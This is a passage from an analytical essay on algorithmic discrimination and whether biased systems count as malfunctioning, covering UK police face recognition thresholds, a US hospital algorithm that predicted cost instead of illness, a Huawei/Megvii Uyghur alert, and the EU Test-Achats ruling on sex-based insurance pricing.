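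Critics doubt that this justifies the lower threshold. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the decision raises the question of whether the technology is useful only if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights" and pointed out that false matches also waste police time.

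The human checks are also weaker than they sound. The software searches 19 million photographs for the faces most like the suspect's, so when it picks the wrong person, an officer will find the mistake hard to spot. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* describes how Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury after a face recognition system flagged him. The force wrote to him, saying that bias in the technology may have led to his arrest. It denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had compared the images themselves, which would mean that the human check had failed too.

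In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales published findings on these searches. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by a company that sells such software, summarises them. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. Some officers relied too heavily on those matches, and forces did not always record their use of the software. When records are incomplete, the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that there were none. In a joint statement, the APCC (2025), which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, had already attributed the absence of known harm more to luck than to design.

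The lower threshold works better if the software's job is to produce leads. Whether it also works better for helping police identify the right person depends on how many of the extra leads are correct. A low threshold helps victims whose attackers are in the database, but it raises the risk of false suspicion for innocent people in the database who resemble a suspect. That risk differs between groups. At 0.8, white people could benefit from the extra detection with almost no risk of false suspicion, at least under the test's conditions. One way to judge the decision is to ask whether police would have kept the lower threshold if every group had the false positive rate of Black women.

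The difference in error rates also hampers investigations, which is a reason to object to it apart from fairness. Suppose that half the people police search for are in the database and the threshold is 0.75. The laboratory's figures then imply that when a search returns candidates, the right person is among them about 97% of the time for white women and about 72% of the time for Black women. A match is therefore much weaker evidence when the search is for a Black woman, and an officer who gives all matches the same weight will waste time on false leads.

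A defender of the separable view can accept most of this. Testers can sensibly measure the errors at every threshold without taking a moral position, and leave police chiefs or Parliament to decide how many false suspects are worth one more caught offender. But the software has no single error rate until somebody chooses a threshold, so testers need that moral decision before they can say whether the software works.

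### The duty to find out

The Court of Appeal had already considered untested live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, sued after the force used such cameras near him in a shopping street and at a protest. He won on several grounds, one of which was that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras.

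The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The court also held that the force had breached this duty, because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software had no unacceptable bias by race or sex. Bridges did not have to prove that the software was biased. The supplier had kept details of its training data secret for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not relieve the force of its duty.

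The force had also argued that an officer checked each match. The judges thought this was not enough, because the duty concerns how a public body reaches its decisions and because people also make mistakes in recognising faces.

After *Bridges*, bias testing is part of ordinary due diligence, and a police force must check face recognition software for bias even if no harm has come to light. This suits assurers, because the court asked for evidence of how the software performs and accepted that somebody independent could supply it. A supporter of the separable view could fairly reply that the duty comes from equality law and not from the meaning of "working", but testers have to measure error rates by group in either case.

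The duty requires a force to investigate and to take the results seriously, but it does not set a maximum gap in error rates between groups or require the force to choose the fairest threshold. A force that knowingly keeps a biased setting might satisfy the duty and still face a claim of indirect discrimination. It would then have to show that the setting was a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

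Such testing can happen slowly, and it cannot give outsiders confidence if the organisation keeps the evidence to itself, as the history of the Police National Database shows. The Home Office upgraded the search software in 2021, the year after the ruling. Its own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups, according to Wilding and Boffey. It commissioned independent tests in the winter of 2023 and published results two years later. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only about a week before publication. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

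In late 2025 Shaun Thompson, a campaigner against knife crime, was suing the Metropolitan Police after its live facial recognition cameras misidentified him and, by his account, officers held him for 30 minutes. Essex Police responded to evidence of bias more cautiously than the NPCC had and temporarily stopped using its live cameras (Liberty Investigates, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*).

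### A fault that better software can reduce

The Home Office plans to replace the biased algorithm with a new one. In December 2025 it planned to test the replacement in police work early in 2026, and expected it to be in use that year. By November 2026 the date had slipped to 2027, when forces can start to introduce the new algorithm, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). That is more than two years after police chiefs learned of the problem. The ministry also promised a legal requirement for independent bias testing and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. These plans follow a public consultation that closed in February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) sets them out as proposals for legislation.

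In 2025 the ministry said that police could use the replacement algorithm at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". In 2026 it went further and called the algorithm "without bias". The earlier wording is safer, because a test with too few people can miss a real difference. Even the old software showed no statistically significant difference in false positives at a threshold of 0.85, although the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women.

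Large relative differences also persist in much better software. According to research cited by CaraComp, the best-performing system of March 2025 had a false positive rate among women from West Africa older than 65 that was 358 times its rate among men from Eastern Europe between 35 and 50. These are two very different groups, and both rates could be tiny despite the large ratio. The difference is still a good reason for police to test each new version themselves.

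Of the ways an AI system can discriminate, this one has the strongest claim to be a malfunction. The software's task is to tell people apart, and it does so less well for some of them. We can see that a false match is a mistake without a theory of justice. Better tools were also available. The police version dates from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec has updated it several times since. By the comparative standard of Floridi and colleagues, the software is therefore probably dysfunctional for Black women. Developers can also teach it to distinguish Black women better without harming anyone else, whereas evening out the errors of a risk score often means giving up something else of value.

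None of this requires the inseparable view. Someone who thinks that working and acting ethically are separate matters can call the software faulty simply because it makes avoidable errors, and add that the errors are also unjust. But the fault in the software does not explain why police chiefs lowered the threshold again after it had been raised. By then they knew about the unequal errors and had a setting that reduced them, but they judged the extra leads to be more important. They were choosing whom to expose to more false suspicion, and they have to justify that choice whether or not the software counts as broken.

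## A hospital programme that predicted cost instead of illness

Testers found the fault in the police software by counting its errors for each group, but that method would have missed the fault in an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted medical costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues traced the problem to the developers' choice to predict cost instead of illness.

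### How the hospital chose patients

Many American health systems run programmes that give people with complex medical problems help from dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who will benefit most. To identify those patients directly, a hospital would need to know how each person would fare with and without the programme. Developers instead assume that people with the greatest needs will benefit most, and predict need from past records.

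By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The tool in the study was Impact Pro, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Optum, part of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, sells it to hospitals.

Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs and scores from a large academic hospital, and the patients' later medical records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, all insured. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

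At the 97th percentile of the programme's scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. The evidence for severity came from laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, which depend less on what a doctor chose to write down than a list of diagnoses does.

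Black people made up 17.7% of the patients above the automatic threshold. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated what that share would be if equal scores meant equal health. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share rose to 46.5%.

That figure measures the gap, but a hospital could not expect to reach it with better software. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which nobody knows in advance, and it only ever replaced white patients with Black ones. When the researchers trained a new model to predict illness, 26.7% of the patients in its top 3% were Black.

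### Why accurate predictions misjudged need

The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. Its label (the outcome that developers train a model to predict) was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Cost was a proxy (a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the thing that matters) for need.

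As a prediction of cost, the score was fair by a common standard, because patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients cost an average of $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were, on average, sicker than white patients whose care cost the same. Their care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or get worse treatment from them. They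 cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition of a white patient and $1,600 on each condition of a Black patient. It offers extra care to anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. As Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." More data or a better learning method would not remove this difference, because it would remain even if the predictions were exactly right for every patient.

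The problem also did not show in average spending, which was 12% higher for Black patients in the study than for white patients. But Black patients had 58% more active illnesses, so the hospital was spending less on them relative to how ill they were.

### What the usual tests could not find

If the specification asked for accurate predictions of cost, the algorithm passed verification. It would have passed even with an added requirement of equal accuracy for Black and white patients. A requirement for each group exposed the problem with the bank's document checker, but here it would have given false reassurance, because it would have applied to predictions of cost instead of illness.

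Comparing the tool with its competitors would not have helped either. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Milliman, an actuarial firm with its own risk scores, noted in 2020 that most such scores are designed to predict costs rather than illness. The comparative standard of Floridi and colleagues is not much use when most tools in an industry rely on the same proxy.

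The fault appears only in validation, when someone checks the cost score against the programme's purpose and evidence about patients' health. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer a way to structure that check. They use the term "construct" for something, such as intelligence or a patient's need for care, that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurements are meaningful and useful as measurements of that construct. They divide it into seven aspects and apply several to this case.

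A measure has content validity if it captures all of the construct it is meant to measure and nothing else. Cost lacks content validity as a measure of health need because a patient's costs reflect her access to care as well as her health. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts other things that should be related to the construct. A measure of need should predict health, but Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Developers can easily miss this because they usually test a model by comparing its predictions with the quantity they trained it to predict.

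Jacobs and Wallach also argue that the score was related to race in a way that a measure of need should not be. They note that only 18% of the patients it identified were Black, although Black Americans have worse health on average. That share is weak evidence by itself, because Black people made up 12% of the sample and so were over-represented among those identified. The comparison of patients with equal scores is much stronger evidence.

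Another of their seven aspects, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people use a measurement. They write that we should not use a measurement in a context where doing so would compromise values we want to uphold. Someone who accepts this as part of validity has mostly accepted the inseparable view, because a measurement that leads to injustice is then less valid for that reason. A defender of the separable view can reject this one aspect and still conclude that cost is a poor measure of need.

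### The sick people it missed

There is a good argument that the discrimination *was* the functional failure. The programme existed to find and help people with complex health needs. The algorithm put healthier people ahead of sicker ones, which is a failure at that job whatever their race. The researchers discovered the failure by comparing Black and white patients, but a hospital manager with no interest in racial fairness would still have had a reason to fix it.

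To test the effect of changing the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different label. They then looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of total costs in top group | Share of avoidable costs in top group | Share of active chronic conditions in top group | Black patients in top group |
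|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model that predicted illness found about 40% more of the chronic illness than the model that predicted total costs, and the share of Black patients among those selected nearly doubled. The model that selected more Black patients was therefore also better at finding sick people. It was worse mainly at finding the patients with the biggest bills.

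### Who decides what the tool was for

An insurer could reply that the argument assumes the wrong purpose, and that the tool worked if it was supposed to help control spending. UnitedHealth made a similar argument in 2019, when it told the Star Tribune that the researchers had found its model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do." Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable label in one respect, since the programme was partly meant to reduce costs and the most expensive patients might offer the largest savings. The hospital also had a financial interest, because its contracts with insurers made it bear some of the risk of high costs.

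Total cost is a doubtful label even for an insurer that cares only about money. Obermeyer and colleagues report that these programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The insurer should therefore look for patients with high *avoidable* costs. The model trained on total costs found 18.7% of these patients, hardly more than the model trained on illness, while the model trained on avoidable costs found 21.5%.

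That last model's top group was 21.0% Black, compared with 14.1% for the model trained on total costs. So more than half of the racial difference between predicting total costs and predicting illness would disappear if the insurer pursued its own aim more competently. The remaining difference, between 21.0% and 26.7%, reflects a real conflict between saving money and finding the sickest people. Somebody has to decide which of these the programme is for, so further testing can't resolve the conflict.

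Theories of artefacts differ on whether designers or users determine a tool's function, but the practical question is who may set the standard for a test. The vendor is well placed to say what it designed the model to predict, and predicting total costs is right for some uses, such as planning a budget. But the hospital was using the scores to choose patients, and a vendor that sells a tool for that use cannot reasonably ask testers to ignore it. UnitedHealth also said in a statement that the product identified gaps in care, which doctors could then address, "especially in underserved populations", so by its own account the product was meant to do more than predict costs.

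The hospital has a better claim to state the purpose, because it runs the programme and decides how to use the scores. But it should have to state the purpose before the tests, and give doctors and patients the same explanation it gives its accountants. If it tells doctors that a high score indicates a patient with complex needs, it can't later defend the score on the grounds that it predicts cost.

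A hospital might instead announce that it gives extra nursing to the patients likely to cost it the most. A tool that found those patients would then work as intended, and critics would have to argue that this purpose was unjust. The racial gap might still count as a misfunction, since a different label would have largely avoided it, but that is doubtful if the hospital knew about the gap and accepted it to control costs. The separable view is most useful here because it lets critics condemn the programme without showing that the software was broken.

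### How the vendor and researchers responded

Optum repeated the analysis on its own data, covering 3.7 million commercially insured patients, and got the same result. At equal risk scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than its white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company, without pay, on a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same type of model and the same inputs. The new label cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

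The company still called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a 2019 news report in the AI Incident Database. It said hospitals were supposed to use the cost model alongside other information, most importantly the doctor's expertise. The programme did work that way for patients below the automatic threshold, but the doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

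New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive that October. They told the company to either show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. This put the burden of proof on the company, much as Wang and colleagues later proposed for predictive systems in general.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) treats the case as a failure of several professions. It suggests that data scientists may not have realised how unequal access to care would affect a cost label, that ethics staff may not have known how to audit for it, and that doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This is speculation about what people knew, but it is a reason not to leave the check to one profession. A data scientist can measure the gap between cost and illness, but may need a doctor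 to explain why it matters.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, so changing the label still requires judgement. Milliman pointed out that when people face barriers to getting care, their illnesses may never appear in insurance claims. A model trained on recorded diagnoses could then classify undiagnosed patients as healthy. A 2026 review, *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, similarly warns that proxy outcomes may capture access to care instead of disease, and adds that unequal conditions can influence doctors' diagnoses. Laboratory results help to check a label, but only for patients who have had the tests.

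Researchers have also looked for ways to detect a bad label with less data. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presented a method called AEquity, based on how easily a model learns from each group's data. The paper reports a test on the three labels from the original study, using 1,024 patient records with equal numbers of Black and white patients. This sample, 3% of the available data, was reportedly enough to identify the label that minimised the bias. A hospital could use such a method before paying for a full model. But somebody must first think of measuring illness and collect the data, and the method would probably not reveal a bias shared by all the candidate labels.

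### The federal rule on patient care tools

American law now covers such tools explicitly. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a rule applying this ban to "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). The term covers paper flowcharts as well as software (Crowell & Moring, *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*). Hospitals and other covered organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations*, 2024).

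The rule also requires these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The hospital's algorithm left out race, so a search for racial inputs would have missed it, but a hospital would still have had to identify it because it used age and sex. A reviewer who then examined only the inputs would not have found the fault, which was in the label.

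The rule's provisions on tools were still in force in 2026. A federal court had struck down its provisions on gender identity in October 2025. In June 2026 HHS said that it would continue to enforce the protections against discrimination based on race, age, disability and other grounds, and it confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the remaining provisions still applied.

How strictly HHS will enforce them is less certain. The American College of Radiology warned in 2025 that HHS's intentions were unclear after the department reorganised and removed guidance from its website. HHS (2026) then announced on 23 July that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a brief from the health policy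 research organisation KFF, discusses how the change could affect racial disparities in health.

Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may also affect how the department treats decision tools. The cost label is a clear example of disparate impact, because the developers left out race and there is no evidence that they meant to disadvantage anyone. If HHS pursues only intentional discrimination, a hospital could use a similar label with little risk of federal action, even while the rule on tools remains in force.

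## Systems that discriminate because they do what they were built to do

Unlike the hospital algorithm, some systems sort people by ethnicity or sex on purpose. Chinese companies tested software that alerts police to Uyghur faces, and European insurers charged men and women different prices until a court stopped them. When such a system sorts people accurately, a tester may find nothing wrong with it, which makes it a hard case for anyone who thinks discrimination is a kind of malfunction.

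### An alarm for Uyghur faces

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from north-western China who have faced mass detention and heavy surveillance by the Chinese state. In *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, described a confidential test report found on Huawei's European website. The report, dated January 2018, covers a system for recognising faces in video. Huawei supplied the cameras, servers and cloud platform, and the Chinese company Megvii supplied the face recognition software.

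Huawei's testers listed dozens of "basic functions" that they had verified. The software "passed" tests of "Uyghur alert" and of determining a person's ethnicity. According to *Huawei tested AI software that could recognize Uighur minorities and alert police* (The Washington Post, 2020), the system could scan the faces in a crowd and alert the authorities when it detected a Uyghur. The test report is a simple piece of verification, but IPVM gives no error rates, so we don't know how well the software performed.

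Huawei deleted the document after IPVM asked about it. It said this was "simply a test" with no real-world application, and that it supplied only general-purpose products. Megvii said its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the story slander. A week later Huawei said it was investigating. IPVM's article, last updated in October 2021, reports no result.

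There is strong evidence that the companies built and tested the alert, since the document came from Huawei's website and Huawei did not call it a forgery. There is less evidence that police used this system, because the test report does not identify anywhere it was used. However, IPVM had separately identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used software to detect Uyghur faces, and had reported that China's three largest camera makers all offered it. A later US State Department human rights report mentioned the alarms, but it cited the December 2020 media reports and so was not independent confirmation. The Atlantic's *The Tech Site That Took On China's Surveillance State* (2023) includes the story in a series of IPVM scoops about Chinese surveillance companies, many of them produced with major newspapers.

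Better accuracy would make such a system worse. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera each day, and 1,000 of them are Uyghurs. The first version of the software flags 60% of the Uyghurs and 1% of everyone else, or 600 Uyghurs and 990 others. The second version flags 99% of the Uyghurs and 0.1% of everyone else, or 990 Uyghurs and 99 others. A tester would call this a great improvement, and non-Uyghurs would be better off, but police would receive alerts about 390 more Uyghurs a day because of their ethnicity.

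A test for equal treatment gives an equally strange result for the Uyghur alert, which is designed to go off only for Uyghurs. The alert could treat everyone alike only if it stopped working as designed. The bank's document checker, by contrast, would improve if its developer reduced the minority's error rate to the majority's.

A critic might count recognising ethnicity from a face among the impossible tasks that Raji and colleagues describe, but that objection would no longer apply if the software proved accurate.

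### Accurate prices that a court ruled out

Men cause more serious traffic accidents than women, while women live longer on average and use more health care. A customer's sex therefore helps an insurer predict how much the customer will cost.

Suppose that 15% of young men and 10% of young women make a claim on their car insurance each year, and that each claim costs €6,000. The average cost is €900 for a man and €600 for a woman. If we ignore overheads, an insurer that charges these amounts has set the right price for each group. But the 85% of men who make no claim still pay €300 more than women who make no claim. Charging everyone the same is also open to complaint. If the insurer has equal numbers of men and women, the single price is €750, and women pay €150 more than their group costs.

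A 2004 European directive banned sex-based differences in premiums and benefits in new insurance contracts (EU Law in Charts Project, 2012). But it let countries opt out if accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the opt-out. The consumer association Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law, and Belgium's constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the opt-out was valid.

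Before the court ruled, its adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, argued against the opt-out in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, she thought that only "clearly demonstrable biological differences" could justify treating men and women differently. EUbusiness reported her saying that economic and social conditions strongly influence life expectancy. On this argument, insurers were using sex as a convenient stand-in for factors such as work, diet and habits. Courthouse News reported that she called it "extremely inappropriate" to link risk to inborn qualities such as race and gender.

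The court reached the same result on narrower grounds in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011). It reasoned that the directive was meant to make insurers charge men and women the same, and that the preamble described the opt-out as an exemption from this rule. The directive was therefore based on the assumption that men and women are in comparable situations when they buy insurance. The court held that an exemption with no time limit worked against the directive's purpose and was incompatible with the ban on sex discrimination in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It accepted that lawmakers could introduce equal pricing gradually, but declared the opt-out invalid from 21 December 2012.

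The court did not find that the insurers' statistics were wrong. One could object that it assumed what was in dispute, because young men and young women are not obviously in comparable situations if young men really cost more to insure. The judges relied on the directive to treat the two groups as comparable. A legal blogger complained in *C-236/09 Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats and Others* (2011) about how easily the court had "put on the coat of the legislator". The ruling therefore only weakly supports the idea that accurate pricing by sex is discriminatory under any law. It better supports the narrower claim that once lawmakers have decided that two groups are comparable, accuracy is not enough to justify treating them differently indefinitely.

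Insurers had opposed the change. In Insurance Times' *Advocate-general deems gender-related insurance pricing in violation of discrimination law*, a spokesman for the British car insurer Sheilas' Wheels called the charge of discrimination a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how car insurance works. Insurance Times' *ECJ legal adviser says insurers must not charge men and women different rates* reports that the head of the European insurers' federation warned of effects on the price and availability of cover. The warning was reasonable. If half the women in the example found €750 too much and gave up their insurance, the average cost of the remaining customers would rise to €800.

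After the ruling, insurers had almost 22 months to stop using sex to calculate premiums and benefits. In its *Client briefing on Test-Achats case judgment* (2011), Clifford Chance expected a fundamental change in countries including Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. European Sources Online lists the guidelines that the European Commission issued after the judgment on applying the directive. But if men and women differ on average in how far they drive or which cars they choose, prices that reflect those things can recreate part of the old gap even when the formula leaves out sex.

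Insurers could obey the ruling and still do their job, because they can price risk in other ways. The Uyghur alert has no acceptable version, because its function is to identify people by ethnicity. Huawei and Megvii could remove it and keep the rest of their video system.

### What the makers intended

Whether these systems work depends on what gives a tool its function. In *Bias and Miscomputation* (2025), Manganini describes a family of theories that base a tool's function on what its designers meant it to do. Some versions also require the tool to be capable of doing it. For software, the specification records those intentions and sets the standard for correct behaviour, as Floridi and colleagues also hold.

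On these theories, both systems work. The Uyghur alert works if it detects Uyghurs. Sex-based pricing works if the prices match expected costs, and it worked as well after the court's deadline as before it. This fits the separable view, because testers can find that a system works and leave others to condemn it.

The awkward cases arise because we can't tell what a machine's makers intended just by examining it. Manganini discusses an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke that the same melting wire may be a fault in one designer's machine and intended in another's. A phone designed to wear out early is functioning properly when it does. Megvii said that it did not design its products to label ethnic groups. If that is true, the alert is an unintended effect and perhaps a misfunction, but if it is false, the same software is working as intended.

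A defender can reply that the real intention counts, and that a test report listing the alert as a basic function is better evidence of that intention than a statement to the press. That seems right, but it doesn't fully settle whose intention counts. Huawei said it took no part in developing the software that determines how customers use its technology, so each company could attribute the intention to the other.

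In another family of theories, a tool's function depends on why people kept making it, not on what its designers intended. Manganini mentions the idea that the true function of high-heeled shoes is to oppress their wearers, if that effect explains why the shoes have lasted. By this standard, if police forces kept buying the software because it picks out Uyghurs, then picking out Uyghurs is its function, and Megvii's denial is irrelevant. Likewise, the function of pricing by sex is to match premiums to costs, if that is why insurers kept it. Both systems still count as working, however.

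### What the users require

Buda and Primiero (2024), in *A Pragmatic Theory of Computational Artefacts*, argue that users have their own requirements, which may compete with the specification. Their definition of users includes designers, developers, manufacturers and policymakers as well as the people who operate the system. They consider a system correct when the uses that all these people require of it converge.

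Manganini illustrates this with traffic lights. A fault keeps one light red a few seconds too long, so traffic on both roads stops, and pedestrians learn to cross then. The designer sees a glitch, but for the pedestrians the lights are working well. If enough people rely on the delay, the designer may rewrite the specification to include it.

Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, extend the theory to machine learning. They count a use as an error when the specification explicitly forbids it, not merely because nobody foresaw it.

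This fits the insurance case well, because policymakers are among the users. Before the deadline, insurers and lawmakers in countries with the opt-out both accepted prices based on sex. Afterwards, software that still set European premiums by sex was in error, even if nobody had changed its code. Similarly, a tax program with last year's rates stops working without any change to its code. The comparison is imperfect, because the tax program now calculates the wrong tax, whereas the insurer's estimate of each group's claims is as accurate as before and only the premium is wrong.

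Buda and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a home insurer's system suggests higher prices for people who live near a volcano. They call these prices correct to some degree, but unfair. They suggest that the conflict between correctness and fairness may be a "false myth", because it can disappear if we measure accuracy against an ideal, unbiased population instead of biased data. This idea helps with a hospital whose records understate how ill its Black patients are, but it helps less when the difference in risk is real. Young men might drive as carefully as young women in an ideal society, but an insurer has to pay for the accidents that actually happen.

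The theory's result is worse for the Uyghur alert. The developers, the hardware maker, the police and the government officials may all have the same requirements for it, in which case the system is correct under the theory. Uyghurs who walk past the camera have requirements too, but they are not users in any ordinary sense.

If the theory included everyone a system affects, the requirements would no longer converge, and the alert would not count as correct. But no burglar alarm would count as working either, because burglars object to them. We can count the Uyghurs' objection and ignore the burglars' only if we decide whose demands are justified, which is a moral question that we can't answer by finding out what people want from a system.

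### What a society demands

Ferrario gives the surrounding society a larger role. On his account, every AI system has a "trustworthiness profile", a list of commitments it must keep to function correctly, and the people and institutions around the system decide what goes on the list. The list might include accuracy above 90% and a false positive rate of no more than 7.5% in any demographic group. For Ferrario, two systems with the same technical function are the same system only if they also have the same profile and the same level of trustworthiness.

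The *Test-Achats* ruling in effect added a commitment to the profile of European pricing systems that premiums must not differ by sex. If an insurer kept its old formula, its system would then not function correctly. This matches the practical situation, in which a product that had been acceptable needed replacing. But Ferrario also holds that a system does not persist if its profile changes. A court ruling could therefore end a pricing system's existence while the same program kept running on the same computer.

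The Uyghur alert raises a more serious difficulty because Ferrario's account does not require every profile to include fairness. In one of his examples, a toy system's only commitment is accuracy, because its maker cares about nothing else. In another, a company adapts a chatbot for a country that requires censorship of politically sensitive topics, and compliance becomes part of the new system's profile. If Megvii and the police asked only for accuracy and reliability, a Uyghur alert that was both accurate and reliable would meet all its commitments, and Ferrario would have to call it trustworthy.

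A European regulator would write a different profile, and the software would fail it. But on this account a different profile means a different system, so the regulator and the Chinese police would be judging different systems. Ferrario applies his test of identity to societies with comparable standards, which leaves open how it applies to societies whose standards conflict.

### Ethics applied to purpose and to design

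Ratti divides AI ethics into judging a system's tasks and goals, which he calls "ethics *and* AI", and looking for faults in its design, which he calls "ethics *in* AI". This division helps explain why the two cases differ, although Ratti does not offer a theory of when a system works.

A review of the Uyghur alert is useful only if it questions the system's task and goal. The task is to label a face as Uyghur and the goal is to alert the police, and both are objectionable. A reviewer who looked only for design flaws might find that the software recognised Uyghur women less reliably than Uyghur men, and ask the developers to add more images of Uyghur women to the training data. That change would make the system fairer by a common measure but also more harmful.

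The insurance case needs both kinds of reviewer. Without examining any insurer's model, the court decided whether prices could depend on sex. Actuaries then had to redesign the models, and a reviewer of the second kind could check whether other data were reintroducing the price difference between men and women.

The division is harder to apply when people can describe a goal in several ways. Huawei says customers use Megvii's software to "prevent crime and create a harmonious social atmosphere", according to IPVM. A reviewer who accepted this as the goal could treat the alert as a detail of the design. To avoid this, she has to judge each function, not just the product's stated purpose. Megvii claimed to have an AI ethics committee, but one man its share prospectus named as a member told IPVM that he had declined the invitation.

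### Whether a harmful tool can work

The Uyghur alert is a problem for the inseparable view. If a system that discriminates does not work, then an alert that reliably identifies Uyghurs does not work. We could then no longer say that the alert works and should not exist, which seems obviously true.

Describing this system as broken has practical consequences. A human rights investigator needs to know how many people the alert exposes to the police, and a Uyghur deciding whether to walk past a camera needs to know whether it will recognise her. Telling either of them that the system does not work would be dangerously misleading. People also tend to repair things that don't work, and an engineer who improved this system's performance on the usual tests would make it more harmful. Finally, calling the discrimination a "malfunction" suggests an accident and understates the responsibility of those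 who ordered the alert.

Defenders of the inseparable view can reply that a system's maker has no special authority to decide what counts as working. Suppose a shopkeeper rigs his scales to add 50 grams to everything he sells. The scales do what he wants, but an inspector will call them faulty, because law and custom determine what a shop's scales are for. A society could likewise hold that no machine is working correctly if it reports people to the police for their ethnicity.

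The reply works fairly well for insurance. If an insurer bought pricing software in 2013 and found that it charged women less than men, the insurer could reasonably reject it as unfit for use in Europe. The vendor could hardly cite the accuracy of its statistics as proof that the software worked.

This argument is weaker for the Uyghur alert. Rigged scales mislead the customers who rely on them, but an accurate alert gives police the information they want. It also matters which society sets the standard. IPVM notes that the software is legal in China. If local law and officials decide what counts as correct, the alert works there, and critics can't call it a malfunction where people suffer from it. The same problem arises when the law changes over time. Before the *Test-Achats* ruling took effect, critics of sex-based pricing in countries with the opt-out would have had to admit that it worked,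 and could have called it defective only after they had won.

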